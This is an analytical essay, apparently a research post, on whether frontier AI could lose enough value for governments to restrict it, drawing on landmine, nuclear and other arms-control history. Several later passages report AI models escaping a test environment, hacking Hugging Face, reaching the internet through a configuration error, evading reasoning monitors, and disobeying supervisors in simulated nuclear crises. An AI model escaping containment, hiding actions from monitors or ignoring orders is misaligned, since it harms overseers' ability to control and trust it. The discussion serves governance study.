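The governments that left the landmine treaty behaved as though they expected criticism. They promised to keep respecting the laws of war and helping mine victims, and Estonia said it had no plans to acquire the mines. Four defence ministers recommended leaving together, which spread the blame, though neighbours with a shared defence plan had reason to coordinate anyway. The United States stressed that the mines it sent to Ukraine were "non-persistent", because they become inert when their batteries run down, which suggests that it still felt some stigma about supplying them.

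But the stigma was too weak to stop the five countries, whose parliaments all approved withdrawal by large majorities. Dozens of governments expressed regret over Lithuania's departure from the cluster treaty, and none is known to have punished it. The announcements about mines came three years after the invasion of Ukraine. Stigma may have delayed the decision, or armies may equally have taken time to study the war.

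Stigma may matter more after countries leave a ban. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have announced plans to produce antipersonnel mines. If Estonia and Latvia never do, the ban will have continued to restrain them somewhat even after they left it.

### What holds a member in

A state that expects to lose little from a ban has little reason to insist on inspectors or penalties, which are hard to negotiate and could be used against it. The balloon declaration had neither, according to an essay in Cabinet (2003). The mine treaty does require members to destroy their stocks within four years and report every year, and a meeting of members can send a fact-finding mission to a state it suspects of breaking the treaty. But the treaty has no routine inspections, and a member can leave by explaining its reasons and waiting six months.

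The treaty's incomplete membership was a larger weakness. Russia, the neighbour that Finland and the Baltic states feared, had not joined, so they gave up mines without any Russian restraint in return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mines had a net value of 1 to such a country in 2005 and that belonging to the treaty brought a political gain of 2. The country would join, but if the threat of invasion later raised the net value of mines to 4, it would leave unless leaving carried a penalty of more than 2. The American threat to Japan's fishing catch in the 1980s was such a penalty. Finland and Poland faced nothing like it, and their most powerful ally had never joined the treaty.

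The duty to destroy stocks probably does more than any other rule to keep members from taking up a banned weapon again. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015, so it could not simply take them out of storage when it changed its mind. It has to pay for new ones and wait for them. This delay could matter a great deal in a short crisis, but much less to a government planning for the next 20 years.

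There is little evidence that weak terms caused these departures. The five countries left within a year of one another, in the same region and for the same reason, so they are closer to one case than five. Stricter inspections would not have stopped them, because inspectors catch members that cheat secretly, and these countries left openly. Inspections might have helped indirectly, by making it safer for Russia and its neighbours to give up mines together, but Russia showed no interest in joining.

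Treaties with stronger terms have also failed when relations worsened. The 1987 treaty eliminating American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles allowed intrusive inspections until 2001. Ford blames the treaty's collapse on missiles that Russia later built in violation of it. He concludes from the naval and other agreements of the 1920s and 1930s that the relief arms control brings is "likely to be at best temporary" when the strategic situation deteriorates. If he is right, better drafting can delay the end of a ban on a weapon that has become valuable, but cannot prevent it.

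## The case that frontier AI will not lose its value

Mines became less valuable to Finland and Poland after the Cold War and more valuable when Russia threatened them again. Many writers on AI expect frontier AI never to go through such a dip. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier AI serves so many purposes that no single substitute could replace it.
2. Companies and armed forces both want it, so either would keep developing it if the other lost interest.
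3. Its strategic value has no visible ceiling, whereas extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating.
4. Its net value will therefore stay high, and governments that restrict only what they can spare will not firmly restrict it.

The conclusion also depends on history. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) lists arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The paper discounts one apparent exception, the 1972 limit on missile defences, on the grounds that the defences would not have changed the strategic balance and that the United States left the treaty once the technology began to look viable. This argument relies partly on hindsight, since both superpowers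 were spending heavily on missile defences in 1972.

### Many uses and no single substitute

Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. They think banning AI from war would be like agreeing in the late nineteenth century to fight without industrial technology. Such an agreement would have had to settle whether civilian railways could carry troops and whether factories could make weapons. Many military uses of AI, such as predicting when a machine will need repair, are just as hard to separate from ordinary business.

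Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager distinguish between how deeply and how widely a technology changes things. Nuclear weapons transformed war but little else, while early information technology reached much of the economy but raised productivity only slightly. They expect frontier AI to have deep effects across many fields. If so, a substitute for one use would remove only a small part of its value. For example, with invented numbers, if AI had ten uses worth 1 each and ordinary software took over three of them, AI would still be worth 7.

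Whale oil, like frontier AI, had several uses, and substitutes took them over one at a time. Having many uses therefore delays obsolescence but does not rule it out. However, AI developers constantly add new uses, whereas whale oil gained new markets only occasionally.

A government may not need to restrict a general technology if it can restrict the uses that worry it. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states tried to regulate submarines, aircraft, poison gas and exploding bullets without giving up engines or chemistry. Some of these attempts failed because the rules did not suit how the weapons were used in combat, not because the weapons were hard to define.

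This is a good objection where the danger comes from a particular use. It is less helpful to someone who fears that a highly capable general system could escape human control, because banning one application would leave the same system running for all the others. Restricting frontier AI would affect every use at once, except those that older or narrower AI could handle.

### Companies and armies want it at the same time

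Governments controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its early decades, and its economic value was unclear. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, contrast this with AI, which private companies develop and would probably continue to develop whatever governments did. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that commercial and military demand reinforce each other. Companies would still compete for customers if governments agreed to stop competing for military advantage, and armed forces would still push development forward if companies agreed to slow down.

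Spending suggests that buyers expect a great deal from AI. Nvidia, whose chips train and run most frontier models, reported data-centre sales of $15 billion in the year to January 2023 and $115 billion in the year to January 2025, and its sales have grown further since. These figures are audited, but they measure what customers spent on chips, not what they gained from using them. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used its chatbot, ChatGPT, every week. That count is unaudited, and many of those people paid nothing.

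Dasdan cites OpenAI's changes of legal form as a sign of how much capital the competition requires. OpenAI began as a non-profit, set up a "capped-profit" company in 2019 and later became a public benefit corporation, which removed limits on raising money.

A government deciding whether to restrict AI will act on what it expects to lose, even if it and investors are wrong about what AI is worth. Scharre and Lamberth warn that armed forces see AI as "game-changing" and may refuse limits for that reason, although their investments often fall short of the hype. Both expect these perceptions to become more realistic as armed forces gain experience with AI. Dasdan thinks restraint would not be easy even if returns were weak, because a firm cannot give up a small advantage while its competitors keep it.

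Governments have restricted some technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Countries without nuclear weapons run nuclear power stations under inspection, and the chemical industry has continued to operate under the ban on chemical weapons. In the nuclear case, it helped that power stations generally use low-enriched uranium, while bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Dasdan argues that AI has no such dividing line, because the same models, training methods and chips serve both purposes. He concludes that stopping military AI would mean stopping economic AI.

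That conclusion is too strong, because a government could also restrict only the largest systems. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than most AI work, and Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states might restrict large-scale computing if they could observe or track it. Such a limit would leave most commercial AI alone but forbid the most capable systems, which companies and armies expect to value most. Governments would also have to revise it as developers learned to get the same results from fewer chips.

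Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine as confirmation of his argument. Within two years, both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to using thousands, despite years of international discussion about governing weapons. The example shows how quickly armies adopt a useful technology in wartime, but it is weak evidence that restrictions on AI would fail, because Russia and Ukraine had never agreed to limit drones.

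### A value with no visible ceiling

Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country has a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. They see "no obvious plateau" in the value of AI. If 200 surviving warheads could destroy everything an enemy government cares about, one more adds almost nothing. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager believe these diminishing returns allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on the START treaties, which limited their deployed warheads. If a better AI system always brings a further advantage, no country will ever feel that its AI is good enough.

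*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the nuclear side of this contrast as a formula. Let *V* be the value of disarming the enemy, π the probability that a first strike succeeds in doing so, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of making the attempt. Striking and waiting are equally attractive when

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0

so a state strikes only if *V* is greater than

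*V*\* = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π

With the invented values *I* = 1, *D* = 100 and π = 0.5, the threshold *V*\* is 102. If the enemy hides its missiles in submarines and π falls to 0.1, the threshold rises to 910. More destructive weapons raise it too, so the danger of nuclear war gives both sides a reason to wait.

The paper claims that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, has no such brake. It assumes that the first country to build AGI that serves its interests will completely dominate every other country, leaving them no way to retaliate. It also claims that a country does not reduce the risk of catastrophe by waiting, because its rival will take the same risk anyway.

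The result depends heavily on assuming complete dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage" and treats belief in it as one of several doctrines. People who hold this doctrine expect advanced AI to produce new weapons of mass destruction, or defences that could stop a nuclear counterattack. Dasdan doubts that a lead would last, since rivals might copy or steal the system or discover the same methods.

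Seeking dominance through AI could also provoke an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that leaders who fear another state's "strategic monopoly" may take preventive action against it. That risk lowers an AI project's net value to its owner.

#### Did nuclear weapons level off?

The nuclear plateau was less stable than the argument implies. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books on nuclear strategy, reports that the superpowers kept competing after each could survive a first strike. The number of weapons that would survive an attack also varied over time, between types of weapon and between the two countries. The political scientists Lieber and Press accept that nuclear weapons produced a stalemate in the later decades of the Cold War, but argue that much more accurate delivery systems have since undermined it.

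AI could further undermine nuclear deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI might locate missiles and submarines from intelligence data, or how autonomous weapons might be fast enough to destroy command posts before anyone could order retaliation.

The superpowers limited their nuclear arsenals while they were still competing, so governments can apparently agree to limits before a technology's value has completely levelled off. But if AI could destroy an enemy's ability to retaliate, it would be very valuable to every nuclear power, which supports the claim that AI's value is still rising.

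The lack of a visible plateau in frontier AI's value is weak evidence that none exists. Zaidi and Dafoe limited their claim to how things looked in 2021. Lieber and Press date the nuclear stalemate to about the mid-1960s, two decades after the first atomic bombs. Someone judging nuclear weapons in 1946 could have said just as reasonably that their value had no obvious ceiling.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager describe one way the incentive to build more capable AI could level off. If developers learn to make one class of systems reliably do what its makers intend, countries with those systems might see little reason to build riskier ones for a modest gain in capability. The incentive would persist if each advance made a first strike more promising or even just improved political forecasting. The researchers say nobody yet knows which will happen.

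### Eight comparisons with earlier weapons

Dasdan extends the contrast with nuclear weapons to chemical and biological ones, and compares them with AI on eight dimensions.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military only | High, military only | Extreme, military and economic |
| Separating civilian from military uses | Partly possible | Possible, by enrichment | Impossible |
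| Verification | Observable facilities | Observable materials | Unobservable software |
| Cost to reputation | High (taboo) | High (stigma) | Low (prestige) |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time to respond | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Motives | Military only | Military only | Military and economic |

AI rates worst in every row, and Dasdan concludes that it is harder to govern than any weapon states have successfully controlled. The ratings are his own judgements, and he offers the paper as preliminary work. The table also contains fewer than eight independent reasons, because the rows on strategic value, motives and the separation of uses all count against AI for having economic uses.

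Several ratings are open to dispute. Dasdan calls the barriers to entry low but puts the cost of frontier development at hundreds of millions of dollars. The chips and data centres used to train AI software are visible, even if the software isn't. Scharre and Lamberth note that chip production has bottlenecks, which the United States used in 2020 to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips. The nuclear powers have kept their arsenals, which would be hard to explain if conventional weapons were good substitutes.

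The row on time compares different things for chemical weapons and AI. For chemical weapons, Dasdan counts from 1925, the year of the Geneva Protocol, to 1993, although armies had used gas on a large scale since 1915. For AI, he uses surveys in which experts gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within roughly two decades.

The table has no row for the danger a technology poses to its owner. Dasdan discusses this danger at length elsewhere and thinks unsafe AI could destroy even the winner of a race. But his "Tragedy Index", which compares how hard it is to coordinate on different problems, treats greater danger as greater difficulty. AI scores about 3,981 if decision-makers take the risk of catastrophe seriously and about 1,000 if they discount it. In the inequality used for the earlier cases, danger to the owner (*d*) instead makes restraint more attractive. The index seems to mix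 how much the world would lose if coordination failed with how hard coordination would be.

Dasdan says what would prove him wrong, such as a verified voluntary pause in AI development that lasts at least 12 months and includes major developers. The pauses that companies announced in 2026 have so far lasted weeks.

### Models lose value but the frontier does not

Individual AI models become outdated very quickly. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 to process a million tokens (words or parts of words) of input with GPT-4, then its best model. By August 2024 it charged $2.50, less than a tenth as much, for GPT-4o, which did better on most tests.

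A leader's advantage can be equally brief. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length before answering in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that performed about as well on many mathematics and programming tests. Dasdan says DeepSeek trained its model with "orders-of-magnitude" greater efficiency and infers that money and hardware do not guarantee a lasting lead. He probably overstates the saving, because the widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run of the model R1 was built on. These examples, from 2023 to 2025, do not establish how long a lead lasts on average.

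Companies that stop using an old model usually replace it with a newer one, just as navies scrapped their wooden ships of the line without giving up warships. The falling value of each model therefore does not show that frontier AI is becoming dispensable. A rule that names particular models or sets a fixed limit on computing power may meet little resistance after a few years because it no longer restricts anything people badly want, whereas a rule that always applies to the most capable systems will restrict whatever is most valuable at the time.

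A cap on future models would at first give up less than the total value of AI, because users could keep the models they already had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's best model is worth 10 and each new generation would add 3. A cap at today's level gives up 3 when the next generation would have appeared, then 6, then 9. If the value of AI has no plateau, the loss grows every year, and so does the pressure to abandon the cap. If each generation adds less than the one before, the loss grows more slowly and may eventually stop mattering.

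### What governments have already restricted

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither gave up much, because the United States had already adopted this policy in 2022 and a leader gains little by letting a machine start a nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI involvement in military decisions could make major wars more likely, which would endanger the country using the AI as well as its enemies.

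Automated retaliation still has value to some governments. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. A country that feared such an attack might want AI to do the same job. The 2024 statement also left both countries free to use AI for early warning and for choosing targets, where militaries have more to gain. It included no way to check compliance, and Scharre and Lamberth think a rival probably could not observe whether a country was keeping AI out of its nuclear command.

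Uncertainty about a weapon's value can also make it easier to restrict early. In a 2018 book excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Paul Scharre argues that states may not want to risk an arms race over a weapon whose military usefulness is unclear. This may apply to AI in nuclear command, which has obvious dangers and doubtful benefits. It applies less well to frontier AI in general, because governments and companies already expect a lot from it.

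The European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025. They include:

- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment
- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons

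Companies sold emotion recognition to employers, and the American company Clearview AI sold police forces access to a database of faces it had collected online. But few large AI companies or European governments depended on these practices. IBM had already chosen to stop pursuing facial recognition, which Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager cite as an example of restraint without state enforcement.

The EU's AI Act made exceptions for prohibited technology that important users wanted. Police generally may not use live facial recognition in public places, but member states can allow it for purposes such as finding kidnap victims, preventing terrorist attacks and locating people suspected of serious crimes. The Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. It places duties on the makers of general-purpose models but does not ban the models.

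This pattern fits the value-first view. Opponents can reply that any government new to regulating AI would start with the easy cases, even if it were willing to restrict more valuable uses later. Europe is also a special case because its AI industry is far behind those of the United States and China, so its governments had fewer leading companies to protect. However, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager note that the French developer Mistral lobbied for looser rules on general-purpose models, arguing that strict ones would stop European firms from catching up.

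The United States denies advanced chips to China while its own companies go on using them, so its export controls restrict something valuable but are not restraint in the sense used for whaling or biological weapons. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager observe that powerful states accept limits on the spread of a technology more readily than limits on themselves, because stopping its spread protects their lead.

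## How frontier AI could cease to be worth having

Frontier AI could lose its value in at least four ways. Narrower systems might do most of the same work. The most capable systems might become too dangerous for their owners to use. Rival governments might find other ways to deter one another, making a lead in AI less important. Or AI might earn less than its buyers expect. Only replacement by narrower systems would be obsolescence, strictly speaking, and each kind of loss would affect different people.

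### Tools and advisers in place of agents

The physicist Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that the danger of AI comes from combining intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He wants governments to prevent that combination and let companies build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three qualities. A self-driving car, for instance, is autonomous but only drives.

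The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a different substitute the same year, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. One part would form theories that might explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. If asked whether a drug would shrink a tumour, it would estimate the chance but would not order the chemicals. It could also check AI agents (systems that act in pursuit of a goal) by estimating how likely each proposed action was to cause harm and blocking the riskier ones.

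If narrow AI systems supplied most of the benefit, most people would lose little by giving up the rest. AlphaFold, a narrow program from Google DeepMind, is probably the best evidence that they could. It has given biologists predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins without a general agent, and its makers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

There are also signs that many users do not need the most capable model. OpenAI released two models in November 2026, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost. But Sol is also a general model, so it could replace Astra for many users without making general AI less valuable.

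Customers are mostly paying for the kind of system that Aguirre and Bengio want to avoid. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, and Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss* (2026) attributes most of the growth to Claude Code, which writes and runs software with little supervision. An AI that only gives advice is also easy to turn into an agent. A user can ask it which action would best achieve some goal, have a simple program carry out the answer, and ask again.

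Frontier AI would still offer something that permitted tools don't to users for whom the main drawback of those tools is keeping a human in the loop. An army may need a drone to react faster than its operator can. An employer saves little if it has to pay somebody to approve each step. AI companies want agents that can do research on the next model, and a government that hopes to dominate its rivals wants whatever they lack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frontier AI is worth 10 to a drug company and 10 to an army, and that permitted tools supply 9 to the company but only 4 to the army. A ban would then take 1 from the company and 6 from the army. As with whaling, most buyers might accept a ban easily while a few powerful users resisted it.

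If substitution were under way, customers who could afford general agents would choose narrow tools instead, and the extra they would pay for an agent would shrink. OpenAI cut Astra's price by 20 percent in November, but competition or cheaper computing could explain that just as well.

### Systems their owners cannot control

Nixon's advisers doubted that an army could control a biological weapon after releasing it. An AI system that pursued its own aims would be even harder to control, because it might resist attempts to stop it. An army would have little use for a weapon that might ignore orders, and a company that sold a system that broke into other people's computers would soon lose customers and face lawsuits.

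*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews two sets of simulated crises in which language models played military or political leaders. All five models in a 2024 study tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally turned to extreme violence or nuclear weapons. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisors by launching nuclear strikes. A model may behave differently outside a simulation, but few commanders would want to test that with real weapons.

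OpenAI has had trouble controlling its models outside simulations. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), several of them escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

#### A draft treaty against superintelligence

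In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, proposed a treaty because of this danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than people at every mental task, do what its makers intend. If so, whoever built one would be in as much danger as everyone else.

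Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted training by the number of calculations it takes:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.

Members would track down existing AI chips and follow new ones from the factory. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If a country tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually take stronger measures to disrupt the project.

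The draft also bans some research, a step it treats as undesirable but unavoidable. It cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, a permitted run of 10^24 operations could match one that had once taken nine times as many. DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times the cap, so the cap would no longer prevent anyone from matching it.

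The draft agreement would let people keep using existing models and makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars, so it would take away only future general systems. A government that believed those systems would escape control would lose nothing it wanted by signing. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government believed this strongly enough, and that the political will for an agreement did not exist.

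#### Value that rises until control is lost

The argument from danger has a timing problem, because AI systems may become more useful with each generation until one escapes control. Their value to their owners would then be highest just before it fell to nothing. Anyone who waited for that fall before agreeing to restrictions would act too late to prevent the disaster.

Scher and colleagues accept that no one can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so they want to stop early. But stopping early means giving up some systems that would have been safe and valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation adds 3 to the value of AI and that the fifth will escape control. A government that knew this would stop after the fourth. If it knew only that the dangerous generation could be any from the third to the tenth, it would have to stop after the second to be safe, and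 would forgo a gain of 6 that it could have had safely. The draft treaty therefore proposes restraint while AI is still valuable, justified by a future danger.

Rivals may also disagree about when the danger begins. If Washington expects to lose control of AI at the fifth generation and Beijing at the eighth, Beijing will expect to profit from three generations that Washington considers catastrophic. Each may also suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to hold back a rival. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) avoids this difficulty by assuming that the signatories see the risk similarly, much as governments did with nuclear war in the 1960s. That assumption is reasonable for a study of how a treaty should end, but it leaves out the hardest part of reaching one, which is agreeing on the risk.

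A cautious country acting alone would not gain much time. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might hold for a couple of years.

OpenAI's latest model supports the objection that usefulness and danger can increase together. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's safety report, which rates Astra as the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" ability to help improve AI itself. In some tests, Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and put the model on sale, so a measurable loss of oversight did not make it unsaleable. That loss falls some way short of losing control, because OpenAI's monitors can still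 catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

#### When the danger passes

Danger can also make a technology lose its value only temporarily. If researchers learned to control a superintelligence, it might be worth more than anything people had built, and only political reasons for giving it up would remain. Scher and colleagues expect their treaty to last until then, perhaps for decades. One possible condition they give for lifting it is a multi-year record of solving the problem of making AI do what its makers intend.

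Finke surveys arms control and environmental agreements from the Washington naval treaty to the Paris climate agreement and finds none that specifies a condition for ending the whole treaty. For a treaty limiting AI computing, he recommends fixing a period in advance, at the end of which a new organisation would decide the conditions for raising the limit. Members could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with the six months required of countries that left the landmine treaty. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken roughly that long, and a member might need to respond if an outsider started building one. A short notice period would make governments more willing to join, but it would also let them leave quickly once AI looked safe, or once it looked indispensable even if it did not look safe.

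If companies and armies left finished systems unused with no improved version on the way, that would be a sign that the systems were dangerous to their owners. A delay of a few weeks to fix a fault is much weaker evidence, because it suggests that the owner still expects to benefit from the system.

### When being ahead matters less

Germ weapons added little to what the United States could already do with nuclear weapons. A lead in AI might similarly become redundant if a country could protect itself without one.

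*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a way to make frontier AI no longer worth having. The paper, by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI), describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. A state would first spy on its rival's projects. If one looked threatening, the state could secretly interfere with the training, then launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. Knowing this, no state would expect to turn a lead in AI into dominance.

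Suppose, for illustration, that dominance is worth 100 to a government and ordinary uses of AI are worth 20. If rivals would stop nine out of ten attempts at dominance, the expected value of trying falls from 100 to 10, before counting the damage the rivals would do, while the ordinary uses are still worth 20. Deterrence would therefore remove much of the reason to race but hardly any of the reason to have AI, so a government might accept a limit on the most advanced projects but resist one on the rest.

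Sabotage of this kind is possible. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. But Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. If an AI project could recover as quickly, its owner might decide that a lead was still worth pursuing.

Critics doubt that the threat would work well enough. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), question whether states could tell when a rival had come too close and whether an attack would do more than delay it. Jason Ross Arnold's main objection, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that a rival's progress is hard to observe. A state would act too late if it missed the signs, and might bomb a data centre that posed no threat if it misread them.

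Fujimoto and Benz call MAIM a prominent example of arms control for military AI, but a case they cite supports the critics. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show from outside whether an AI system is dangerous, and the methods for examining its inner workings are not yet good enough to convince all experts.

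A threat of sabotage need not be certain to deter, since a government might hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project with even a 50% chance of being sabotaged. But it might also hide the project, bury the data centres or hurry to finish before anyone noticed. Nuclear deterrence became more stable when both sides could protect their weapons from attack, whereas stability under MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, and each government has good reason to protect its own.

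If a lead in frontier AI were becoming redundant, a government able to extend its lead would choose not to, or would let a rival's observers into its largest data centres. Speeches about deterrence would be much weaker evidence of this, because a government can make them while building as fast as before.

### Disappointing returns

Governments have given up on ambitious AI before, without a treaty. In his 2022 Verfassungsblog essay, Maas mentions that in the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. He also writes that other technologies were easier to abandon partly because development took a long time, the payoff was uncertain and there was nothing profitable to sell along the way. He thinks these conditions are weaker or missing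 for AI, and AI sales since then have strengthened that view.

The evidence on what users gain from AI is more mixed than the sales figures suggest.

- Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in 2023 and 2024 and compared their answers with official records. Users of chatbots saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, but the chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or recorded hours.
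- In early 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. They took 19 percent longer with AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster.
- Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years.

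All of these results are at least partly about older systems. When METR tried to repeat its experiment with newer tools, returning programmers seemed to be faster with AI, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. METR also had trouble finding people willing to accept tasks they might have to do without AI. Their reluctance suggests that they valued the tools, but the 2025 experiment had shown that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed. The executives in the Yotzov survey expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years, a useful gain but one that a country could do without.

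#### Losses and long contracts

An AI company may lose money on a product its customers value highly if competition drives prices down, so its profits don't measure the product's worth to them. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of it came from changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that investors can convert into shares, whose value rose with the company's. According to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the company's operating loss in the first half of the year was $693 million on revenue of $16.29 billion, or about 4 cents per dollar of sales. A year earlier, it was $2.14 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion.

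Some of this money circulates among the same companies. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. But Anthropic's five largest customers provide only about a quarter of its revenue, so most of the demand comes from other customers.

Even if sales fell, developers might not accept restrictions for some time. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion on computing and data centres, and it must pay for many parts of these agreements whether or not it uses them. A hypothetical developer that earns 5 a year from its models and owes 6 for computing would save 1 by closing if it could cancel the computing. If it had to pay anyway, closing would leave it 5 worse off, so it would oppose a ban even though it was losing money. Weak returns would make restraint easier only after such contracts had expired or the company had gone bankrupt.

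How this affects restriction depends on whether AI also stops becoming more capable. If it does, a government that feared losing control of future systems has less to fear. In the earlier inequality, usefulness (*g*) would fall, but so would the gain from rivals' restraint (*h*) and the political gain (*r*). A ban on further development would then meet little resistance but also do little good. Existing models would remain dangerous, since the ones that hacked Hugging Face could do it again, but rules on their use would address that danger better than a limit on new models.

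Restriction would be easier and more useful if AI became more capable but no more profitable. Each company would pay for an expensive new generation of models mainly to keep up with its competitors, and all of them might welcome a limit, as the naval powers did in 1922.

If customers cancelled or cut back their use once they were free to, that would be a better sign of disappointing returns than a fall in share prices. So far they are buying more. Mint reports that Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month.

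### What AI companies held back in 2026

AI was therefore still valuable when its leading developers began to hold some of it back in the summer of 2026. OpenAI did so three times.

| Announced | What OpenAI held back | What continued or followed |
|---|---|---|
| August | Some training, for two weeks, and its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for longer | Smaller training runs and work on products |
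| September | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |

The August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also linked the rule changes to Astra, then unreleased, which it thought might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. In August, Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

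The September pause began after a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents look for other ways out. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training environment to the outside world, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company repaired these weaknesses and resumed training. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

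OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume frontier training, and outsiders could check only part of its work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, had found further weaknesses in a trial review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

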